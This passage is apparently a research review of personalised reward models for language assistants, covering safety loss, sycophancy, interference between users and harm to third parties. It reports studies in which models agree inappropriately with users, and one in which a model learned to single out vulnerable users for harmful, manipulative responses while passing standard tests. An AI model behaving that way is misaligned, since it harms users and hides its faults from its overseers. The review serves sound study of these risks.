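Fitting a reward model to one person can also damage abilities unrelated to that person's tastes. Dong and colleagues call this the personalisation tax. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' judgements, and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of chat quality, reasoning and safety.

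On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, fine-tuning made the models much better at predicting users' preferences, but their accuracy on the safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, fine-tuning hardly changed their accuracy on either users' preferences or the benchmark. The users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are simulated, so nobody knows how large the loss of accuracy would be for real users with strongly differing tastes.

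The traits on which the P-SOUPS users differ don't concern safety, so the models probably didn't become less safe because users preferred unsafe responses. They may have forgotten some of their earlier training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened language models' safeguards. If forgetting is the cause, fine-tuning on pooled judgements might do similar damage. Dong and colleagues compare each model only with the model before fine-tuning, so their figures don't show how much of the loss comes from fitting individuals.

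The experiment also tested only the reward model, not the responses of a policy steered by it. How much harm a worse reward model does depends on the policy's responses and how the developer steers it. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses to some prompt are unsafe. If the reward model's scores no longer separate safe responses from unsafe ones, best-of-16 will show the user an unsafe response 1% of the time, the same as without steering. If the reward model scores unsafe responses above safe ones, the figure rises to 15%. After a 20% loss of accuracy, the reward model could still score the safe response higher in most pairs. Reinforcement learning would be riskier because it exploits such errors more thoroughly.

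### Do people choose the response that agrees with them?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how often people prefer the more agreeable response. A language model rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. In a check against human labels, about 92% of the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched.

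The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF is a collection of crowdworkers' judgements published by Anthropic.

| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
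| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preferred responses were only modestly more agreeable, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, such as a poor excuse for letting down a friend, Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable response.

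These averages are reassuring about pooled rewards but provide little evidence about personal ones. If half of Community Alignment's annotators had a gap of +20 points and the other half had one of −17, the average would still be 1.5. A pooled reward would then be almost neutral about agreement, while personal rewards would favour much more agreeable responses for half of the users. Since the dataset links judgements to individual annotators, researchers could estimate how much the gap varies between them.

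Reward models that score responses against written criteria carry another risk, because a harmless-sounding criterion may favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring guides for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for supportiveness penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". For each value, the researchers then trained one 3-billion-parameter policy on scores from its guide and another on scores from a guide that rewarded the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the policies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites.

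The gap grew throughout training. But the researchers deliberately picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and the effects of 20 random values went in both directions. Although none of the guides was fitted to a real user, the result suggests that developers of methods such as P-GenRM should check what their criteria mean in practice. If a user says they value supportive answers, the reward model could turn this into a criterion that penalises disagreement.

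### What happens when the model reads about the user

The other evidence on personalisation and sycophancy comes from in-context personalisation, so it bears only indirectly on personal reward models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a chatbot to agree inappropriately with a particular invented persona. They sent these to 14 language models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the persona. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

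A profile of a different persona made little difference, so the increase doesn't come from just having a profile in the prompt. The increase fell to 2.4 points when about 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding separated the profile from the message. The messages were a stress test aimed at synthetic personas, so these figures don't show how often real users would get sycophantic responses.

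*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used two weeks of real conversations in which 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers gave five language models either these conversations or a memory profile based on them, then asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts were adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

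| | Sycophantic without context | Change with the conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

GPT 5.1 did not become more sycophantic when given information about the user, though even without context it failed to suggest any fault in 41% of responses. In the other models, information about the user may not be the main cause of the increase. Conversations that contained nothing about the user raised the rate by 15 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suggest may have mattered more than the information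 itself. The study used only ten conflicts and all its participants were students, so the size of the increases could be quite different with other conflicts or participants.

Memory can make responses worse in other ways. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested for irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers and sycophancy, using 1,700 questions based on 20 users' long dialogue histories. Adding a memory system lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%, depending on the memory system and the language model. On 100 questions with factual errors related to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. The questions were synthetic and meant to invite these failures, so the results overstate how often they would happen in ordinary use.

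A reward model that takes a profile as input, as SynthesizeMe's does, might favour agreement for the same reasons these policies do. A weighted sum fitted only to a user's choices doesn't use a profile, so it can become sycophantic only by learning it from those choices.

### A safety term that users can't outweigh

The most common proposal is to personalise only within limits that apply to everyone. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) puts universal values such as honesty and harmlessness ahead of personal preferences, and Cai and colleagues suggest combining the personal reward with a shared safety model.

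Adding a shared model's score to the user's personal reward can still leave an unsafe response ranked first. This happens if the shared score is 2 points lower for the unsafe response than for a safe one, but the personal reward is 3 points higher. The problem is worse in a weighted sum that includes safety as a base score, because a user's choices could give safety a negative weight. A filter avoids both problems by removing unsafe candidates before the personal reward ranks the rest.

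*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes a version for sequences of actions, in which the policy maximises the user's own reward while keeping a shared measure of cost below a threshold. Each user can have a different threshold, and the most permissive one defines the safety consensus. A developer who copied this definition would let the least cautious user set the limit for everyone, so a threshold fixed by the developer would be safer.

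A filter suits clearly dangerous responses better than sycophancy, which is usually a matter of degree. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops steering from increasing agreement is β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. For the user who believed the myth, with β = 1, the penalty is log 4, or about 1.39. This lowers the chance of a response that repeats the myth from 50% to the original 20%.

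Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that agree no more often than the original, the one their penalty produces stays closest to what the uncorrected reward would have produced. But the penalty can't make a policy less sycophantic than the original, and the developer needs a reliable way to detect both false claims and agreement with them. They did not test this exact penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

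### Limits on how far the weights can move

A developer can also limit how far each personal reward departs from the pooled one. If the personal part can raise or lower any response's score by at most 0.5, it can change the lead of one response over another by at most 1. In the myth example, the pooled reward favours the correction by 1.05, so no personal reward could reverse that preference. A personal reward could still reverse the earlier pooled lead of 0.41 for short answers. The limit protects judgements on which most users clearly agree while allowing ordinary differences in taste. But it also restricts users whose tastes are unusual and harmless, who have the most to gain from personalisation.

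Methods that retrain many weights need a different kind of limit to prevent forgetting. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes SafeLoRA, which compares a model's weights before and after safety training to find the directions in which that training moved them. If a later update points too far from those directions, SafeLoRA projects it back onto them.

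In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested methods from continual learning, which aims to train models on new tasks without losing old abilities. Across three tasks and three model families, these methods left the models less vulnerable to harmful requests than standard fine-tuning did. The best method, DER, also preserved performance on the new task. The experiments fine-tuned models on users' task data, such as maths problems, rather than on their preferences. The results are most relevant to P-DPO and to separate adapters for each user. A weighted sum doesn't need this protection, because its base scores stay fixed when a new user arrives.

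### Judgements after reflection

A developer can also try to collect better judgements instead of restricting the reward. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had a language model discuss people's judgements with them and then predict further ones. In the discussion, the model suggested what they might be basing their decisions on and what other features they could consider. In two studies with 30 participants in total, its predictions were 9% to 12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the discussion. Participants judged whether a character in a simple game behaved respectfully, or what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. The studies therefore show that reflection can make people's judgements easier to predict, but not that chatbot responses based on those judgements would serve them better.

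Delayed ratings come closer to measuring whether a response helped. Anderson and colleagues recommend tracking outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. But delayed ratings are scarce. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected about nine per person in two weeks, too few to fit a detailed personal reward. A developer could use immediate choices to learn about style and use the delayed ratings only to fit one or two weights, such as how much the user values agreement.

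Users can also state what they want. Anderson and colleagues propose letting them choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks a problem through with them, and a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes letting people's preferences about their own preferences restrict what a system may do, including how far it may shift their beliefs. A user could then rule out flattery in advance, even if they later chose flattering responses.

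### Testing correctness separately

Even with these safeguards, the developer still needs to check the steered responses against facts. The developer can write questions with known answers and have simulated messages suggest a wrong answer to some and the right answer to others. The policy should answer them using the pooled reward, each user's personal reward and another user's reward. The main measure is how often it accepts the wrong answers. The developer should also count how often it disputes the right ones, because otherwise a policy that disagrees with everything would get a perfect score.

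The test needs around 570 independent questions for each version of the policy to detect a rise in inappropriate agreement from 20% to 27%, which is about the size of the average effect in the Meta study. The developer should also look at the results for individual users, since a small average rise could come from a few people whose personal rewards strongly favour agreement. In that case, the developer could limit the personal part of the reward for those users alone and leave everyone else's personalisation intact.

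## Checking whether other people are made worse off

Even if a personal reward serves one user well, personalisation may give other users worse responses, change a model they share, or harm someone outside the conversation.

### Users who lose what pooling gave them

In the example of 100 users, 60 want short answers and 40 want long ones. A pooled reward gives everyone short answers and satisfies 60. Suppose a personalised system identifies each user's taste correctly 80% of the time. It satisfies 48 of the 60 and 32 of the 40, or 80 in total. But 12 people who used to get the short answers they wanted now get long ones.

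The less accurate the system is, the more people lose:

| Tastes identified correctly | Users satisfied | Users who gain | Users who lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| 65% | 65 | 26 | 21 |
| 80% | 80 | 32 | 12 |
| 95% | 95 | 38 | 3 |

The best methods predict about 65% of new users' choices on PRISM. If they identified users' lasting tastes with the same accuracy, a net gain of five users would come from 26 people gaining and 21 losing. The comparison is loose, because predicting a single choice isn't the same as identifying a lasting taste.

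A developer can prevent most of these losses by requiring more evidence before overriding the pooled default. Suppose the system estimates each user's taste twice, with independent errors and 80% accuracy each time, and gives long answers only if both estimates show that the user prefers them. The chance of wrongly switching someone who likes short answers falls from 20% to 4%, so on average 2.4 people lose. Fewer people gain (25.6 instead of 32), but the number satisfied rises from 80 to 83.

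This caution disadvantages people with the less common taste, who have to supply more judgements before they get responses that suit them. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) makes a similar objection to deeper personalisation in general. Users in the minority have to do more work and give up more privacy, and they may see harmful responses repeatedly before the system adapts.

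Dong and colleagues published results for each of their eight simulated PersonalLLM users, which show who gains and who loses. The table gives reward accuracy in percent.

| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 83 | 82 | 82 | 78 | 86 | 73 | 58 | 35 | 72 |
| Separate model for each user | 87 | 80 | 77 | 80 | 89 | 89 | 73 | 71 | 81 |
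| Shared model with user embeddings | 90 | 83 | 85 | 88 | 86 | 95 | 88 | 57 | 84 |
| GPO | 83 | 46 | 76 | 79 | 80 | 84 | 49 | 81 | 72 |

User 8 is the minority user, who agrees with the majority only a third of the time. The pooled reward model predicts this user's preferences with 35% accuracy, so reversing its predictions would be more accurate. A separate model raises accuracy to 71%. The shared model with embeddings has the highest average accuracy, but it reaches only 57% for user 8.

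Compared with the pooled reward, GPO lowers accuracy for four of the eight users, though it helps user 8 more than any other method does. User 2 falls from 82% to 46%, which is worse than guessing. A developer who compared only averages would miss these changes, because GPO and the pooled reward have the same average accuracy.

Even separate models, which learn nothing from other people's judgements, do slightly worse than pooling for users 2 and 3. Dong and colleagues write that separate models and the embedding method improve results for all eight users. That is true compared with the reward model before it was trained on any of these users' judgements, but not compared with the pooled reward model.

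Differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance, the users are simulated, and the figures measure predictions rather than responses. Even so, the figures are good evidence that a method can have a respectable average while predicting poorly for a user whom pooling served well.

### Interference between users

Sharing what a model learns across users lets it fit a personal reward from few judgements. Sharing also allows interference, where learning from some users makes the model worse for others.

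In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, simulated students arrived one after another, and each asked 24 questions. For each question, the system showed two answers in different teaching styles and the student picked one. The researchers scored each method from 0, for showing random pairs, to 100, for always showing the two answers the student would like best.

With eight new types of student, a method that learned about each student from scratch scored 30, while two methods that also learned the average taste of earlier students scored 23. The researchers suggest that the average pulled students towards styles that didn't suit them. Using earlier students' tastes did help among 350 students whose preferences combined traits from a common list. There, one of these two methods scored 37, compared with 27 for learning from scratch.

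The researchers' own method, CODuel, learns both the average taste and how individual tastes vary around it. Before each choice, a shared model predicts it using earlier students' preferences, and a second model predicts it using only the current student's choices. As a safeguard, CODuel uses the shared model only while that model has been the more accurate of the two for students who have already finished.

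To test the safeguard, the researchers simulated users whose tastes had nothing in common. Without the safeguard, the shortfall from the best possible choices was 13% larger with sharing than when learning about each user alone. The safeguard reduced this difference to less than 1%. In a second test, which scrambled the teaching styles separately for each student, sharing did no measurable harm even without the safeguard.

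CODuel scored higher than a method that learned each student separately for all eight new types of student. Its lead ranged from 4 points for someone retaking the course to 23 for a teacher preparing a class. These are averages over about 44 simulated students of each type, so some individuals may still have done worse with CODuel. The safeguard also depends on an average over past students, so it can allow sharing that helps most students but harms the next one. The paper offers no guarantee against this.

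A developer could add a similar check for each user, and stop using other people's data for anyone whose choices the model predicts less accurately with that data. This would need a fairly long history from each user, because after ten judgements the check would often be wrong by chance.

### One user's feedback in a model that others use

A developer can prevent new feedback from spreading between users by keeping the shared part of the reward fixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes recent personal rewards as a shared representation φ combined with separate weights λ_i for each user, which is the weighted sum λ_i · φ(x, y) described earlier. If the developer freezes φ, as Shenfeld and colleagues do, a new judgement from user i changes only λ_i, so the reward for user j, λ_j · φ(x, y), stays the same.

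Retraining φ removes this protection, even if the developer still stores separate weights for everyone. In the earlier example with base scores for detail and warmth, response A scored (0.8, 0.1) and response B scored (0.3, 0.9). A user with weights of (0.2, 1.0) gave A a reward of 0.26 and B a reward of 0.96. Suppose that retraining on other people's feedback raises A's warmth score from 0.1 to 0.9. The user's reward for A becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.9 = 1.06, which is higher than B's 0.96, even though the user's weights haven't changed and the user has given no new feedback.

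The same applies to anything else that users share. Meta Reward Modeling starts every new user from shared weights, and P-GenRM's most elaborate version averages in scores based on similar users' choices. If the developer keeps updating these shared parts with new data, one person's feedback can affect the responses others get. In P-DPO, fitting tokens for a new user doesn't affect other users as long as the policy's weights stay fixed, but another round of training on everyone's data can.

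If the shared part is frozen and its base scores don't measure humour, no set of weights can represent a new user who cares mainly about jokes. Freezing also doesn't reduce the influence of the people whose judgements trained the shared part. Most developers will therefore want to retrain it occasionally, and they need a way to measure how retraining affects everyone else.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, define such a measure. The participation externality of person n on person m is

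Γ(n, m) = U_m(model trained on everyone) − U_m(model trained on everyone except n),

where U_m is the average benefit that person m gets from the model, compared with a random choice between the two options. A negative value means that m would be better off if n had never taken part.

Suppose ten people's judgements train one shared policy, which gives short answers as often as people chose them. Six people prefer short answers and four prefer long ones, so 60% of answers are short. Without one of the four, the figure would be six out of nine, or 67%. If an answer of the preferred length is worth 1 and any other answer is worth 0, that person's participation lowers the average value of an answer by 0.07 for each of the six and raises it by 0.07 for each of the other three. With 100 people in the same proportions, one such person's participation would change the average by only about 0.006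 for each of the others.

People who contribute to a pooled model can increase their influence by exaggerating their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when choices are partly random, a contributor can benefit from choosing more consistently than their real preferences would. For example, someone who only slightly prefers short answers could pick them every time. If the shared part of the model is frozen and each person has separate weights, exaggeration would change only that person's own responses.

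Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated how a single shared model would affect 2,387 real annotators from Community Alignment. They fitted each person's preferences as a weighted sum of 15 features, then calculated how much that person would benefit under several ways of combining everyone's preferences. With either ordinary pooled training or the model that maximised total benefit, some people did worse than they would with random choices.

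One proposed remedy is a welfare floor, a minimum benefit that the model must provide to each person. The developer then maximises the total benefit while meeting every floor, which in practice means giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below theirs. In the calculation for Community Alignment, nobody fell below the chosen floor, but the average benefit shrank as the floor rose. Most of this reduction came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

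These results depend on the 15 features and on the assumption that preferences are weighted sums, and no annotator saw responses from the resulting models. A floor at the level of random choice is also a weak guarantee. A better floor for a personalised system would be the benefit the user would get from the pooled reward. If the system stores separate weights for each user, the developer can enforce this floor by returning anyone who falls below it to the pooled reward.

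### When feedback itself is harmful

The ten-person example assumes everyone gives honest feedback about their own tastes. The effect on others can be much larger when someone tries to manipulate a shared model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that feedback from one ordinary user could change a model's answers for everyone, including its factual claims.

Users can also cause harm without meaning to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one experiment, some of these users were easy to influence and approved of responses that encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful responses, while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else.

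The model recognised these users from cues in the conversation, so another person who showed the same cues could get harmful responses without ever having approved of one. This is a dangerous kind of interference, because feedback from some vulnerable users makes the model worse for others like them.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the test scores. Removing harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in another the model learned a subtler form of manipulation instead.

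Williams and colleagues did not test a separate model for each user, but they expect separate models to make the problem worse. The harm from a reward fitted to one vulnerable user's choices would probably fall mostly on that user, though, while a shared model can affect everyone who resembles them.

The researchers designed the simulated users to approve of harmful responses, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such feedback is among real people. But it does show how easily a developer could miss the problem. If 2% of users are affected, a review of conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including no affected users. A review should therefore concentrate on users for whom training changed the responses most, and on conversations like those in the training data.

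### People outside the conversation

Freezing the shared part and setting floors protect only people who use the system. Other people need different protection, and a distinction in *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) helps explain why. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effects on others. It has social alignment if it pursues the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects.

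Two examples illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment. In the first, a developer who wants to avoid racial bias leaves race out of the data for a system that screens job applicants. The system still makes biased decisions, based on names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, since the system doesn't do what the developer wanted. In the second, a social network's recommendation system keeps users engaged, as intended, but greatly increases political polarisation, and its developer leaves it running, which is a failure of social alignment.

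A personal reward model is a tool for direct alignment, with the user as the person whose goals count. (The company that runs the chatbot also has goals, which may conflict with the user's.) Making the reward model more accurate can make social alignment worse. In the earlier example, a user asks for help with a complaint about a colleague. Suppose an accurate draft benefits the user by 1 and harms nobody, while an exaggerated draft benefits the user by 2 and harms the colleague by 3. Counting both people, the accurate draft is better by 2. A perfect personal reward model would still score the exaggerated draft higher, while a less accurate one might score the accurate draft higher by mistake.

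In principle, the developer could subtract the harm to others from the user's reward. But that harm is hard to measure, because the person affected, such as a colleague, isn't there to report it, and the user may describe the situation unfairly.

Korinek and Balwit accept that nobody can write down a complete measure of society's welfare for an AI system to maximise. They propose relying instead on the comparisons that society can agree on. For example, most people would agree that a complaint shouldn't contain invented accusations, but they wouldn't agree on how angry it should sound. Better engineering can fix many failures of direct alignment, but conflicts between a user and other people usually also need outside rules, such as laws and social norms.

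### Personalisation within bounds

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) apply similar reasoning to personalised language models. They argue that such models could serve people whose dialects, disabilities or values current models neglect, but they list risks to society. A model that adapts to its user's opinions could increase polarisation, because people would encounter fewer views that differ from their own. Someone could personalise a model to produce abuse or propaganda. The benefits might go mainly to people who can pay, and training many versions of a model would use more energy.

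This list is based mostly on experience with search engines, social media and recommendation systems. Kirk and colleagues wrote it before personalised assistants were widely available and describe it as a first version. It is a useful guide to what developers should check, but it doesn't show how large any of these effects would be.

They propose three levels of rules, and no level can override the ones above it:

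| Level | Who is responsible | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company that provides the model | Responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence |
| 2 | That company, or the company that builds a product with the model | Other restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several views on a contested question |
| 3 | The user | Personal preferences within the limits set above |

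A personal reward model would operate at the third level, choosing among the responses that the first two allow. The user could then have a rude or sarcastic assistant but not one that writes hate speech. In the complaint example, a company could forbid invented claims about real people and leave the tone to the user.

The main objection is that somebody has to set these limits. Kirk and colleagues complain that today's models reflect the preferences of a few developers and paid raters, but their second level lets the same companies decide what everyone else may personalise. They acknowledge that these decisions depend on values and leave open which principles a company should follow. They also assume that companies will act responsibly or that governments will make them. Anyone with enough skill can also remove the limits by modifying an openly released model.

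Wojtowicz and colleagues face the same objection, that their floors give power to whoever sets them. They reply that ordinary training already involves such choices, unannounced, because the selection of raters determines whose preferences count. Written limits at least let people see the choices and argue about them. This is a good answer to the view that having no limits would be neutral, but it doesn't settle who should decide, which they leave to others.

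Disagreement about who sets the limits matters less when the limits are narrow. A ban on threats or invented accusations has wide support, and it leaves users free to choose style and, mostly, opinions. But narrow limits won't prevent polarisation. Responses that are each acceptable may still, over a year, reduce the range of what a person reads. A developer can't detect this by applying rules to single responses and would have to study users over a longer period.

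### A test for harm to other people

A developer can measure most of these harms by comparing the personal reward with the pooled one, user by user. The developer should decide how much loss is tolerable before collecting any results, because a developer who has seen the results can always choose a limit that the system passes. For style, the rule might be that at least 95% of users must prefer the personal responses at least 45% of the time. The limit should be much stricter for factual accuracy and safety.

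The blinded trial described earlier can provide the data if users also score the responses from both rewards. Subtracting one score from the other for each user prevents differences in how generously people rate, or how hard their questions are, from affecting the result.

Counting the users who preferred the pooled responses gives a misleading estimate of the share who are worse off, because each person makes only a few comparisons. Suppose every user prefers the personal responses 53% of the time. With 12 comparisons each, 31% of users would still choose the pooled response more often by chance.

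The developer should instead estimate how much users' true preferences vary, using the method described for that trial. Suppose the average preference for the personal responses is 53%, and individual preferences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 points. Then about 39% of users would be worse off than with pooling and about 23% would fall below the 45% limit, so the system would fail the test despite its average gain.

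In the same example, the tenth of users who lose most would prefer the personal responses only about 34% of the time. The developer should use half of the comparisons to find these users and the other half to measure their loss. Some users will appear to be in this group only by chance, so using the same comparisons for both steps would overstate the loss. Even with the split, the developer will miss some of the users who lose most, so the result may understate their loss.

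The developer should also compare the users who get the poorest responses under each system, who may be different people. With GPO, for example, the user with the lowest reward accuracy changed from user 8 to user 2.

A group passes only if its results are precise enough to rule out a loss larger than the margin. Finding no significant loss in a small group isn't enough. If a group truly has no preference between the two rewards, ruling out a loss of more than 5 points takes about 620 independent comparisons, with 80% power and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a system whose true loss is exactly 5 points.

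**Retraining without one user.** Whenever the developer retrains a shared part, they should also train a second version without one person's data and compare the responses that everyone else receives from each. Two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models, so the developer should also repeat the original training with a different random seed. Only a difference larger than this random variation is evidence of that person's influence.

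Repeating this for every user would take too much computation, so the developer should start with the users likely to have the most influence, such as those with unusual tastes and those who supplied the most data. Kirk and colleagues cite one project in which five contractors supplied half of the judgements. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive a formula that estimates, without retraining, the effect of giving one judgement slightly more weight, but it holds only for their simplified model.

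To check the effect on people outside the conversation, the developer can write prompts that involve someone else, such as complaints, references and negotiations, and generate responses with both rewards. Raters can judge each response from the other person's point of view and count the false or unfair claims about that person. The raters are only stand-ins, but their judgments give the other person's interests some weight in the test.

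Researchers have carried out parts of this test, though mostly with simulated users or simplified models:

| Part of the test | Closest published work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences for each user | Dong and colleagues, for eight users | Simulated users, and reward accuracy rather than responses |
| Share of users who lose | Not reported directly, but Dong and colleagues' figures give two of the eight for separate models and four for GPO | The same |
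| Worst tenth | Cai and colleagues, for PRISM users | Reward accuracy rather than responses |
| Margin fixed in advance | Wojtowicz and colleagues' welfare floors | A limit on how the model is chosen, not a test of its responses |
| Removing one user's data | Wojtowicz and colleagues, for real annotators | A calculation from fitted preferences, not a retrained language model |

The PRISM-X trial's existing human judgements would allow a better version of the first three parts. Each of its 530 participants rated both the pooled and the personalised model in up to four conversations. Four ratings per person are far too few to identify who was made worse off, but the ratings from all participants together could give a rough estimate of how much the gains vary, and so of how many people would have been better off with the pooled model.
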